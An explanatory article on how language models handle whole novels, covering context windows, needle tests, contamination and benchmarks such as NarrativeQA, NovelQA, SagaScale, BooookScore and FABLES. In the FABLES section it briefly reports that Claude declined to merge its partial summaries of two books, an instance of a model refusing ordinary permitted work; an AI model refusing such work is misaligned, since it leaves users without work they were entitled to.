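# How well language models understand whole novels, and what this implies for story-arc accounts of their behavior

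## What counts as understanding a whole novel?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, write summaries and hold conversations. Since 2023, some of these models have been able to take in an entire novel at once. Researchers have tested whether they also understand it by asking them questions about the book, having them write a summary, or giving them statements about the plot to mark as true or false. Models tend to do better when a single passage holds the answer than when the answer depends on the whole book.

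Some accounts of how models behave in long conversations hold that models have learned from fiction the arc of a story, from set-up through reversal to resolution, and that they follow it. These accounts seem to assume that models understand whole stories to some degree, so poor results on whole novels might be evidence against these accounts.

### Tokens and context windows

A model takes in text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The exact count varies because developers split text differently. For *The Great Gatsby*, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) gives a count of 61,689 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 64,000 from the number of words, and *100k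 context windows*, an Anthropic company announcement from May 2023, gives 72,000.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text on which the model trained. The instructions, the book, the question and the model's answer must all fit inside the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

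In 2023, Claude's context window grew from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of roughly 3,700 tokens per chapter in forty older English-language novels, so 9,000 tokens is about two chapters. By 2024, windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens were common, and a million is now usual for the leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The table compares the lengths of some well-known novels with these window sizes. The exact counts are from Karpinska and colleagues, and the rounded ones are estimates by Belcak and colleagues.

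| Novel | Length in tokens | Smallest common window that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | about 37,000 | 128,000 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 61,689 | 128,000 |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 129,908 | 200,000 |
| *Little Women* | 235,118 | 256,000 |
| *Great Expectations* | about 245,000 | 256,000 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | about 640,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *War and Peace* | about 753,000 | 1,000,000 |

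*Anne of Green Gables* is too long for a 128,000-token window by fewer than 2,000 tokens. New fiction is about the same length, with the 67 books that Karpinska and colleagues collected, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, averaging 127,000 tokens. So space is no longer the obstacle for most novels, but a model may still have trouble using a book that fits. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect called context rot.

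### Local facts and global comprehension

In an invented novel of forty chapters, Marta Oller inherits her father's ferry company in a river town. She keeps on his old bookkeeper, Pell, and quarrels with her brother Ivo about money. In chapter 30, the ferry's hull gives way in calm water and eleven passengers drown. Here are three questions about the novel.

*What does Pell hand Marta on her first morning?* One sentence in chapter 2 has the answer: a brass key to the office safe.

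*Why won't Ivo sign for the bank loan?* The answer is in a few paragraphs of chapter 9. Ivo says he has nothing to pledge, Marta asks about his half of the company, and a few lines later he admits he sold it to pay for his wife's treatment. A reader has to combine several remarks, but they are all in one scene.

The book never states that Pell knew the ferry was unsafe, but four details together leave little doubt that he did. In chapter 4 he starts walking to work by the bridge, two miles out of his way, and tells people the exercise is good for his knees. In chapter 15 Marta notices that the accounts list no hull repairs for three years. In chapter 22 Pell talks his nephew out of a job as a deckhand, and in chapter 36, after the funerals, he pays for a stranger's headstone. Each of these details has an innocent explanation when read on its own.

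The questions differ in evidence scope, which is how much of a book a reader needs to settle a claim. Karpinska and colleagues had readers sort claims about novels into three scopes: one or two consecutive sentences, a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, and evidence scattered through the book. The key and the loan are local facts, which a reader can settle from one sentence or passage. The question about Pell requires global comprehension, which means combining evidence from distant parts of the story.

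A question can draw on the whole book without being hard in this way. To answer "How many times does the ferry cross in fog?", a reader could count the crossings without following the plot, because each one is described in plain words. Karpinska and colleagues treat counting questions like this as simpler than questions that depend on something the text only implies. Claims that something never happens can't be proved by any single passage. To confirm that Pell never boards the ferry again after chapter 4, a reader has to know everything that happens after that chapter.

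The boundaries between scopes are also unclear, and a scope label is a reader's fairly coarse judgment about a claim. Novelists repeat themselves and foreshadow, so a claim that seems to depend on one sentence may have support elsewhere that a reader took in without noticing. For this reason, Karpinska and colleagues did not try to mark where in a book the evidence for each claim lay.

Test makers long favored questions about parts of a story over questions about the whole. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) found plenty of tests that dealt with single scenes or the relations between characters, but only a few that required a grasp of the whole narrative. Time explains a good part of this, because somebody has to read an entire book to write a fair question about it, which takes at least eight to ten hours.

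### What readers build as they read

When thinking about Pell, a reader draws on what psychologists call a situation model, a mental representation of what is going on in a story, as distinct from the words on the page. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to several researchers, including Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), and lists characters, causes, time and intentions as parts of such a model. Following earlier research by Zwaan, Sang and colleagues describe a reader who files each event under its time, its place, the people in it, its causal link to earlier events and its bearing on the main character's goals. At the next event, the reader checks which of these entries has to change. If Marta walks from her office to the bank, the place changes and her goal stays the same. When the ferry sinks, nearly everything changes, and an attentive reader also revises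 the cause of Pell's earlier walks over the bridge.

The causal backbone of a story is the chain of events, each causing the next, that leads from the first trouble to the outcome. In the ferry novel it runs from the missing repairs to the rotten hull, the sinking and Pell's remorse. The brass key is not part of it unless the safe turns out to matter. Hicke and colleagues cite Trabasso and van den Broek (1985) and an earlier paper by Lehnert for the view that a person or machine must find this chain before summarizing a story well. They also cite older experiments in which an event's place in the structure of a story predicted whether people would remember it. Sang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using terms from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. Microstructure is the organization of a scene, and macrostructure is the organization of the entire story, which the reader has to infer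 by connecting scenes.

People who understand a novel in this sense forget most of its sentences. Hicke and colleagues cite memory research in which readers of longer stories tended to recall the gist but not the exact details. Karpinska and colleagues had new readers check 152 true-or-false labels on claims about six books, and the readers agreed with the original labels on 148. The four disagreements came from two disputes, one of which was over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the novel mentions once. The reader who got it wrong had read the book, and that mistake alone would not show a failure to understand it.

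Exact recall is therefore the wrong standard for models, or at least an incomplete one. A test of global comprehension measures a model's answers and doesn't require the model to have anything like a situation model inside it. Hamilton and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how models keep track of a story internally and whether they do it as people do.

### Why finding a sentence is not enough

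The best-known test of long contexts is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence into a long text, often made up of unrelated essays, and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. Repeating this at different depths and text lengths shows where the model can still find the fact. Belcak and colleagues ran 125 such trials in texts of 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens. Developers often quote their results. Google Cloud's *Long context* page, for example, advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for the Gemini models.

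In an informal test described in its 2023 announcement, Anthropic changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* so that Mr. Carraway became a software engineer at Anthropic, gave the whole novel to a model and asked what was different. The model answered correctly. A person who had never heard of Gatsby might also find the change by leafing through the pages until something seemed out of place. The altered line clashes with everything around it and makes sense on its own, so a reader could find it without knowing who the characters are or what they want.

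Karpinska and colleagues raise both objections in general terms: a needle stands out from its surroundings, and it can hold only about a sentence of evidence. They report that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, found the needle 100% of the time in texts of 128,000 tokens. Given whole novels and pairs of claims about them, one true and one false, it labeled both claims correctly in 40.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 25%. Command R, a Cohere model, scored 98% on needles and 19.6% on pairs, which is worse than guessing.

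The comparison is a little rough, because the needle score belongs to an earlier release of GPT-4-Turbo and because the model gets credit for a pair of claims only if it answers both correctly. But GPT-4-Turbo judged only about 68% of individual claims correctly, against 50% for guessing, so the strict scoring does not account for the gap. The models did much worse than on needles even when one or two sentences could settle a claim. These scores show that the two tests measure different things, but they come from 2024 models and are little guide to what today's models can do.

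Later needle tests are harder. BABILong, one of the tests that Belcak and colleagues use, scatters short facts through the text of books, and the model has to chain or count them. Counting-Stars places marked numbers in a text, and in one version some of the numbers are wrong at first and corrected later, so the model must work out which ones are correct. These tests require the model to combine evidence, but the surrounding text is still padding, and the tester could replace one book with another without changing any answers.

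Hicke and colleagues accordingly treat a needle score as a lower bound. A model must be able to find Pell's talk with his nephew in chapter 22 to use it, but it may find the talk and still miss why it matters.

### Why famous novels make poor tests

Contamination is the presence of a test book, or of writing about it, in a model's training data. It is almost certain for a famous novel, because the text is all over the internet along with reviews, study guides and plot summaries, and a model can then answer from memory. This probably distorts results most on the questions meant to test global comprehension, because people who write about *The Great Gatsby* discuss why Gatsby fails and what Daisy wants, and seldom mention details such as what was served at lunch. Human readers can also mistakenly draw on sources other than the book. One reader who wrote claims about *Gatsby* for Karpinska and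 colleagues mixed up parts of the novel with parts of the film.

A common check is the closed-book test, which measures how well a model does without being given the book. Hicke and colleagues had nine models summarize 150 out-of-copyright novels, once from the full text and once from only the title and author. Another step used a model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. About 5% of sentences matched no chapter when the models had the full text, compared with 23% when they had only the title and author. Roughly three quarters of what the models wrote without the text therefore corresponded to something in the book. This overstates how much they remembered, because vague sentences match easily and the matching model made mistakes, but they surely remembered some of it.

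Obscure novels make a better test. Hamilton and colleagues ran the same test on forty books that few people now read. Without the text, scores for chapter-by-chapter summaries fell by about a third, and scores for naming each character's last known location dropped to nearly zero. The researchers saw only limited signs of memorization, and some of the remaining score may have come from clues in titles such as *Ruth Fielding Homeward Bound: A Red Cross Worker's Ocean Perils*. Estimates of how much time passes in the story were no worse without the book, which may mean that the models were guessing a plausible span either way.

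However, as Karpinska and colleagues point out, a model with a low closed-book score on a novel may still benefit from earlier exposure to it when given the text. Changing the names does not solve this problem. When they gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from novels with altered names, it recognized the originals and identified the changes. Their results also hint that familiarity helps. GPT-4o, the best model in their study, got 73.3% of pairs right on *The Great Gatsby* and 55.8% overall. The *Gatsby* figure is based on only fifteen pairs, so they rightly draw no conclusion from it.

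The safest test material is a novel published after the model's training data ends, but later models may train on it. Most of the books in the 2024 study were new at the time. OpenAI now gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so its training data may well include those novels and two years of reviews and online discussion about them. Many test makers still use old novels because they are out of copyright.

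## What do question-answering tests on whole books show?

In 2017, researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory and the University of Oxford released NarrativeQA, the first large set of questions about whole books (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*). It contains 46,765 question-answer pairs about 1,567 stories. About half of the stories are books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright texts, and the rest are film scripts. The stories average about 60,000 tokens, and the longest has 430,000.

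### Questions written from summaries

For many earlier tests, people wrote questions while looking at the text, and one sentence was usually enough to answer them. Kočiský and colleagues therefore did not show the books to their question writers, who were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each writer saw only a Wikipedia plot summary, typically about 650 tokens long. The writers had to imagine that they were testing students who had read the book but not the summary, and they could not copy the summary's wording. A second person then answered each question, also from the summary, so most questions had two reference answers.

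A summary of the ferry novel would probably say outright that Pell knew the boat was unsafe. A question writer could then ask "Who knew that the ferry was unsafe?", which has a one-word answer. But the summary's writer had to combine four details from four chapters to learn this, and a model that has only the novel must do the same.

Some of the real questions work this way. One asks which injury kills the hero of *Jacob's Ladder*. Somebody stabs Jacob early in the script, but doctors pronounce him dead only at the end. Other questions are much easier. One short scene in *Ghostbusters II* is enough to work out how the baby Oscar is related to Dana. After looking closely at three of the stories, Kočiský and colleagues judged that most questions required at least several paragraphs and that some required passages from different parts of the story. So questions written from summaries usually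 needed more than a single sentence to answer, but one passage could still be enough for many of them.

### What the early scores measured

NarrativeQA has two settings. The model answers from the plot summary in the summary setting and from the book or script in the full-story setting. The main measure is Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, and compares its length with the lengths of both answers. An answer identical to the reference scores 100.

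The best 2017 model for answering questions from summaries scored 36.3, and the best for answering from full stories scored 14.0. A model given only the question scored 13.2, so having the full story hardly helped. The human score of 57.0 comes from comparing the two reference answers to each question, both written from the summary alone. The paper repeats this figure beside the full-story results, which makes it look like a score for reading the whole story.

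The drop from 36 to 14 mostly shows that the programs of 2017 could not find the right pages, not that the models read whole books and failed to understand them. Neural networks of the time could not process texts of that length, so a search program cut each story into chunks of 200 words and passed on at most twenty of them. The search relied on the wording of the question, which came from a summary and often shared little with the wording of the story. Given only these chunks of the full stories, the model that had done best on summaries, which answered by copying a stretch of text, fell to 6.2, well below the model with no text.

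Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, tried the full-story setting again with newer methods developed for finding answers in large collections such as Wikipedia. One model, the ranker, chose passages, and another, the reader, wrote an answer from them. The best reader used ten passages of 200 tokens each. It had also been trained to fill in missing stretches of text in novels.

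| What the system could use | Kočiský and colleagues, best score | Mou and colleagues, best score |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| Passages found with the question | 14.0 | 29.2 |
| Passages found with the question and the correct answer | not tested | 39.3 |
| The plot summary | 36.3 | 66.9 |

Better search raised the score by ten points, from 29.2 to 39.3. Even when the correct answer was used to help find passages, the system scored far lower than with summaries. This may be because a novel rarely states its plot as plainly as a summary does, and because ten short passages sometimes don't contain everything a reader needs. The score of 66.9 on summaries is higher than the human score of 57.0, but a model's answer can normally match either of two reference answers, while each person's answer was compared with only one.

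Mou and colleagues also sorted 1,000 of the questions by topic. About three quarters concerned events, and 41% concerned how events were related to each other. Their system scored 40.5 on relations between people or things, such as the name of somebody's sister, and 22.9 on causes, such as why a character is angry at the governor. The lower score on causes would fit a model that misses how a story's events cause one another, but correct answers about causes probably also lose points under Rouge-L, because they tend to be longer than names and can be phrased in more ways.

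### Faults in the scoring and the data

Rouge-L can give a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. Suppose the reference answer to the question about Oscar is "her son". The correct answer "Oscar is Dana's child" shares no words with it and scores 0, while the wrong answer "her brother" shares one word of two and scores 50. The same problem affects the human score of 57.0, because two people who understood a summary perfectly would still word their answers differently.

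*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) compared several scoring methods against human judgments. Word-overlap measures ranked models in an order only weakly related to the human ranking. When a language model judged the answers, even a small one, its ranking agreed strongly with the human ranking.

Bonomo and colleagues went through NarrativeQA's test set of 355 stories and 10,557 questions. They removed the film scripts, the plays and some texts that weren't stories. They also removed eight books, with 320 questions in total, because the summaries didn't match the texts and the questions couldn't be answered from the books. This left 138 books and 4,223 questions. A language model then checked the question-answer pairs against the summaries for misspelled names, false assumptions and wrong answers. It changed 38% of the pairs, although many of the changes only reworded acceptable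 text. After the researchers deleted duplicates and pairs in which the model had altered both the question and the answer, 3,785 questions remained. The cleaned set was still difficult for the long-context models they tested, so faulty data is probably only part of the reason for low scores on NarrativeQA.

Many published NarrativeQA scores come from tests that don't use whole books. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large comparison of models, used only the summaries, with one question per summary. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) had also used only summaries, with a model designed for stories. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (March 2026) used 40 NarrativeQA documents of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than most novels, and still scored the answers with Rouge-L.

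Contamination is also worse here than for most tests, because people wrote the questions from Wikipedia summaries in which the answers are explicit, and a model has very likely trained on those summaries.

### NovelQA and its counting questions

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) has 2,305 questions on 89 novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. The question writers, mostly students of English literature, chose novels they had already read and typically wrote 20 to 30 questions on each, along with the evidence for the answers. GPT-4 graded the models' written answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of human graders. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 62.3% right, and GPT-4 got 46.9%. Students who knew the novels but had not written the questions got 90% right on a sample of 100 questions.

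Wang and colleagues divide the questions into three levels. A single-hop question depends on one sentence or a few neighboring ones. A detail question also depends on a sentence or two, but concerns something too minor to affect the plot, such as how many candles a servant lights for a dinner in *Les Misérables*. A multi-hop question depends on several paragraphs, which may be in different chapters. GPT-4 got 63.9% of single-hop questions right, 37.6% of detail questions and 32.8% of multi-hop questions. At first sight, these scores are strong evidence that models handle local facts much better than anything that depends on the whole book.

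Of the 807 multi-hop questions, 463 ask how many times something happens, for example how often Kitty has kissed Walter in *The Painted Veil*. Some ask only how often a phrase occurs, which a word processor's search function can answer. GPT-4 got 21% of the counting questions right. Another 34 multi-hop questions ask about the range of the setting, such as the first and last years of the story or every city in it.

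The detail questions are also unusual, because 206 of the 512 are about the meaning of a sentence or metaphor. Some of these paraphrase a sentence and ask which chapter contains it. GPT-4 got only 13% of the 206 right. The table shows how much the gap depends on such questions. Its "ordinary questions" are about characters, plot, relationships and setting, and their score is an average of the published scores, weighted by the number of questions of each kind.

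| Level | GPT-4, all questions | GPT-4, ordinary questions | Claude 2.1, all questions | Claude 2.1, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 63.9% | about 65% | 65.5% | about 67% |
| Detail | 37.6% | about 56% | 37.7% | about 57% |
| Multi-hop | 32.8% | about 51% | 30.3% | about 50% |

The gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions shrinks from 31 points to about 14 for GPT-4 and from 35 to about 17 for Claude 2.1. Most of the published difference therefore comes from counting, and language models are weak at counting in short texts too. Like *NovelQA*, *L-Eval* (2023) treats counting as a sign of understanding a whole text. Its questions that are supposed to require a global understanding include how many words a story has and who speaks its longest line of dialogue.

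Even the ordinary multi-hop questions often involve collecting facts rather than following a story. The largest group is about relationships, typically whether two names belong to the same person or who the members of a club are. Global comprehension is better tested by a template that the question writers could use, about which episode marks a character's change from good to bad or the reverse. This template belongs to the questions about meaning, of which only 34 are multi-hop. GPT-4 got 62% of those right, about the same as for single-hop questions, but 34 questions are too few to support a conclusion, and a model could have learned the answer for a well-known novel from reviews.

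The test's results are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues cut off the end of any novel that was too long for a model. GPT-4's window held 128,000 tokens, so it never received the last chapters of many of the novels. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) cite GPT-4's answer that Percy Grimm does not appear in *Light in August* as an example of a model overlooking a detail. But Grimm enters late in that book, and the part that GPT-4 received may not have included him. The cut also complicates the finding that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 54% to 32% when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens. Multi-hop questions were probably affected most, since their evidence is spread over more of the book.

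GPT-4 also got 34.3% of the questions right without the book, compared with 46.9% with it, so much of its score could have come from memory.

### How SagaScale builds its questions

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, tried to remove the questions that models can answer from memory. They chose 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, most of them longer than 100,000 tokens and some close to a million. As with NarrativeQA, the questions start from summaries that somebody else has written, in this case from Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, but language models do most of the work:

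1. A model breaks a section of the summary into short statements, and a search program finds passages of the novel that match each one.
2. Another model reads the summary and the passages together and writes a question with a short answer.
3. A model with access to web search checks the answer and rejects any pair that it can't confirm.
4. The researchers count search results for the question's keywords and drop questions that few people seem likely to ask.
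5. The researchers ask four leading models to answer each question without the book. If any of the four succeeds, the question goes.

This reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124, mostly in the last step. When the researchers tested all their models without the books, the highest score was 11.7%. The filter is not perfect, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four models used for filtering, still got 10.4% right without the books. Both scores are far below GPT-4's 34.3% on *NovelQA*. The researchers also checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader would probably score only about 95%.

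Models are most likely to know the parts of a plot that many people have written about, which are often the turning points. If questions that models can answer from memory are removed, the remaining ones are probably more about minor details.

The instructions for writing questions call for evidence from more than one place, but those places can be in the same passage. One printed example is about what happened on the train that made it possible for the engine driver to let Toad escape. The answer, that they passed through a tunnel, comes from one episode of *The Wind in the Willows*, which the paper mislabels as *Oliver Twist*. Another question that passed the popularity check, how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*, can also be answered from a small part of the book.

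### Full text compared with retrieval

Du and colleagues compared three ways of answering questions. In the simplest kind of retrieval, the model gets only the three passages that a search program ranks as most similar to the question, about 1,500 tokens in all. In agentic retrieval, the model writes its own search requests, reads the results and searches again, up to eight times. In the full-text method, it gets the entire novel. Claude Opus 4 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, so its row covers only the books that fit and is not directly comparable with the others.

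| Model | Three passages | Up to eight searches | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, shorter books only | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% |

Models of very different ability all got about half the questions right from three passages that a search program picked from the novel. So for roughly half the questions, a model needs only a tiny part of the novel, as long as the search program finds the right part.

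Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text raised its score by almost 30 points. Some of that gain may come from connecting distant events, but much of it probably comes from no longer relying on a search program to pick passages. With three passages, every model was right or every model was wrong on two thirds of the questions, which suggests that success depended mainly on which passages the program had picked. Of the questions that all the models got wrong, 73% became solvable for at least one of them once it could search repeatedly. The gain from the full text therefore shows that these models can use a whole novel as a source, but it is weaker evidence that they understand the novel as a whole.

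Some models did worse with the full text because they didn't format their answers correctly. On books that fit in its window, OpenAI's o1 got 64.4% right when it searched and 51.7% when it had the whole book. With the whole book, 31% of its answers did not follow the required format. The format instructions came before the novel, so o1 may have understood the book but failed to follow them by the time it answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake in only 0.3% of cases.

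### Do scores fall as books get longer?

As Du and colleagues included progressively longer books, up to a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini declined. Only these four models had context windows large enough for all the novels, so the finding that most models get worse on longer books is based on three models. The decline was modest, with full-text accuracy averaging 6.3 points lower for the whole collection than for books under 128,000 tokens. But the whole collection includes those shorter books, so the drop on the longest ones may be larger.

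One model whose accuracy holds steady on longer books is enough to disprove the general claim that language models can't use a novel-length text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% in June 2025, and newer models can probably do better. But if many of the questions are about local facts, steady accuracy mainly shows that the model can still find a fact among more pages. To test whether it can also combine evidence, researchers need to vary the number of passages that a question requires. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions of one to four steps.

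A test based on literary criticism comes somewhat closer to measuring global comprehension. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) removes a quotation from a critic's analysis of a literary work and asks the model to supply it. To do this well, the model has to understand the critic's argument and which lines of the work would support it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation in 62.5% of 292 cases, compared with 50% for human experts. Memory may have helped, since critics tend to quote the same famous lines. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored 29.1%.

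## Are model-written book summaries true to the book?

Summaries test global comprehension more directly than most questions do. To summarize a novel, a model has to choose which events matter and connect events from the whole book, whereas the person who writes a question has already chosen what to focus on. Summaries are also fairly easy to mark for faithfulness, the extent to which their statements are true to the book, because someone who knows the book can check each statement.

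### Summarizing a book in pieces

In 2023, a novel was too long for most models, so a program had to cut it into chunks for the model to summarize. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared two ways of turning the chunks into one summary. Hierarchical merging works like this:

1. The model summarizes each chunk without seeing the others.
2. It combines the summaries of neighboring chunks. To keep the story continuous, it may also get the merged summary of what came before.
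3. It combines the merged summaries in the same way until only one is left.

A novel of 120,000 tokens splits into 59 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. If the model merges two summaries at a time, it needs six rounds to reduce 59 summaries to one.

In incremental updating, the model goes through the book in order and keeps a single summary:

1. The model summarizes the first chunk.
2. It gets this summary together with the second chunk, and revises the summary to cover both.
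3. It continues to the end of the book, shortening the summary whenever it exceeds a length limit.

Both methods can lose the evidence that a reader of the ferry novel needs. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes chapter 4 without having read that the ferry later sinks. A bookkeeper who walks to work for the sake of his knees looks unimportant, so a sensible summary leaves him out, and the later merging steps can't restore him. In incremental updating, the model has a summary of everything earlier when it reaches Pell's talk with his nephew in chapter 22. It could connect the talk with the walks only if every revision since chapter 4 has kept them. A model could therefore miss Pell's guilt even if it would have recognized it when given all four details together.

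Merging can also make errors worse, because a mistake in one summary becomes source material for the next. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) reduced this problem by bringing relevant parts of the original text back into the process. For the Llama 3.1 models tested, this worked better than plain merging.

### Coherent summaries can be false

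Chang and colleagues collected 100 books published the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 summarize each one twice, once by merging and once by updating. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books. They marked every confusing spot and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They found 353 such spots in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. Chang and colleagues then sorted all of these into eight types.

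| Type of error | What confuses the reader | Per 100 sentences, merging | Per 100 sentences, updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or viewpoint | 1.6 | 2.2 |
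| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The wording is wrong or ambiguous | 0.7 | 0.8 |

They then automated the marking with GPT-4, which gets the definitions, some worked examples and the full summary, and checks each sentence for the eight types of error. The BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which it finds none, so a summary scores 90 if GPT-4 flags 6 of its 60 sentences. When the proofreaders reviewed marks on summaries they had not worked on, they agreed with 78% of GPT-4's marks and 80% of the human ones. Nobody measured how many errors GPT-4 or the proofreaders missed.

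With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1 for merging and 82.5 for updating, and Claude 2 scored 91.1 and 78.6. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2's scores were nearly equal (90.3 and 90.9), probably because it had to revise its summary only a few times. But when the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the updated one for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. For structure, they preferred the merged one by 59% to 35%. Their overall preferences were fairly even, at 54% for merging and 44% for updating.

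None of this measures whether the summaries were true. Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 consulted the books, so a clear summary of the wrong novel would get full marks. For example, "Ivo inherits the ferry company, ignores Pell's warnings about the hull and flees when the boat sinks" is coherent, though every part of it is false. A true summary can also lose points, for instance by leaving out why a character did something.

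Chang and colleagues chose not to score faithfulness because it was so hard to check in such long books, but they did notice false statements. Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari. A proofreader without the book would have had no reason to question this. GPT-4 gave Hari's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, a contradiction that a careful proofreader might notice.

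### How FABLES checked the facts

To check whether a summary is true to a book, researchers need people who know the book, and it can't be one the model learned about in training. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with familiar books in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write ten summaries of each of 25 classics, five from the full text and five from memory. Both models then compared each summary from memory with each full-text summary of the same book by the same model, and judged which was more complete. The full-text summaries usually won. For *Ulysses*, however, the summaries from memory won with most combinations of writer and judge, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* they won by a wide margin with some combinations.

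In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) solved both problems by starting with the readers. They recruited 14 native English speakers, asked them which recent books they had read, and bought 26 of those books. The books average about 121,000 tokens and are mostly romances, thrillers and fantasy novels. The list includes a work of nonfiction (*The Wager*), a novel from 2020 (*Sorrow and Bliss*) and one from 2022 (*Flawless*), although the paper describes the books as fiction from 2023 and 2024. Models may have had some earlier exposure to the two older novels.

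Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split each summary into self-contained claims, such as "Iris Winnow works at the Oath Gazette newspaper in the city of Oath." Readers labeled each claim true, false, partly true or impossible to verify. They gave reasons, quoted evidence from the book where they could, and commented on the summary as a whole. Each reader took about 11 hours to assess the five summaries of one book and was paid $200 for it. The 3,158 labels cost $5,200 in total.

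For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader, who agreed with the first on 91% of 115 claims. In a sample of five books, they also compared the first and last summaries each reader had marked, and found 46 claims that appeared in both. The readers had given both versions the same label every time. So the labels seem fairly reliable, though a difference of a few percentage points between models may not mean much.

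| Model | Largest chunk, in tokens | True | Partly true | False | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Most of what these models wrote was true, and the better models rarely wrote outright falsehoods. But Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each, so even with 91% of claims fully true, about two per summary were not. Only four or five of the 130 summaries were true throughout (Kim and colleagues give both numbers). In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were false or only partly true.

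The ranking doesn't separate the quality of the models from the amount of text they were given at once. All but one of the books fit in a single chunk for Claude, whereas GPT-4 had to summarize an average-length book from about 60 chunks. This difference may have favored Claude, but nobody tested Claude with small chunks or GPT-4 with large ones. Chunk size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo, which could read most of these books in two pieces, was no more faithful than GPT-4.

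There is also some doubt about how Claude received the books. Claude's results cover only 24 books because it declined to merge its partial summaries of the other two, *Same Time Next Year* and *The Guest*. But by Kim and colleagues' counts, both are shorter than 90,000 tokens and should have fitted into a single chunk, leaving nothing to merge.

### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 of the 247 false claims, leaving out those for which the reader's explanation was unclear. The largest group, 39%, concerned the state of a character or relationship. For example, one summary of *Divine Rivals* described Roman Kitt as under pressure from his father to join the family business, when the father was paying bribes to get Roman his dream job. Another 32% concerned events, such as a confrontation in *Yellowface* that never takes place. Claims about causes and effects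 made up 11%, as did claims about the whole book, such as whether the story is told in order. The remaining 7% or so concerned characters' thoughts and feelings.

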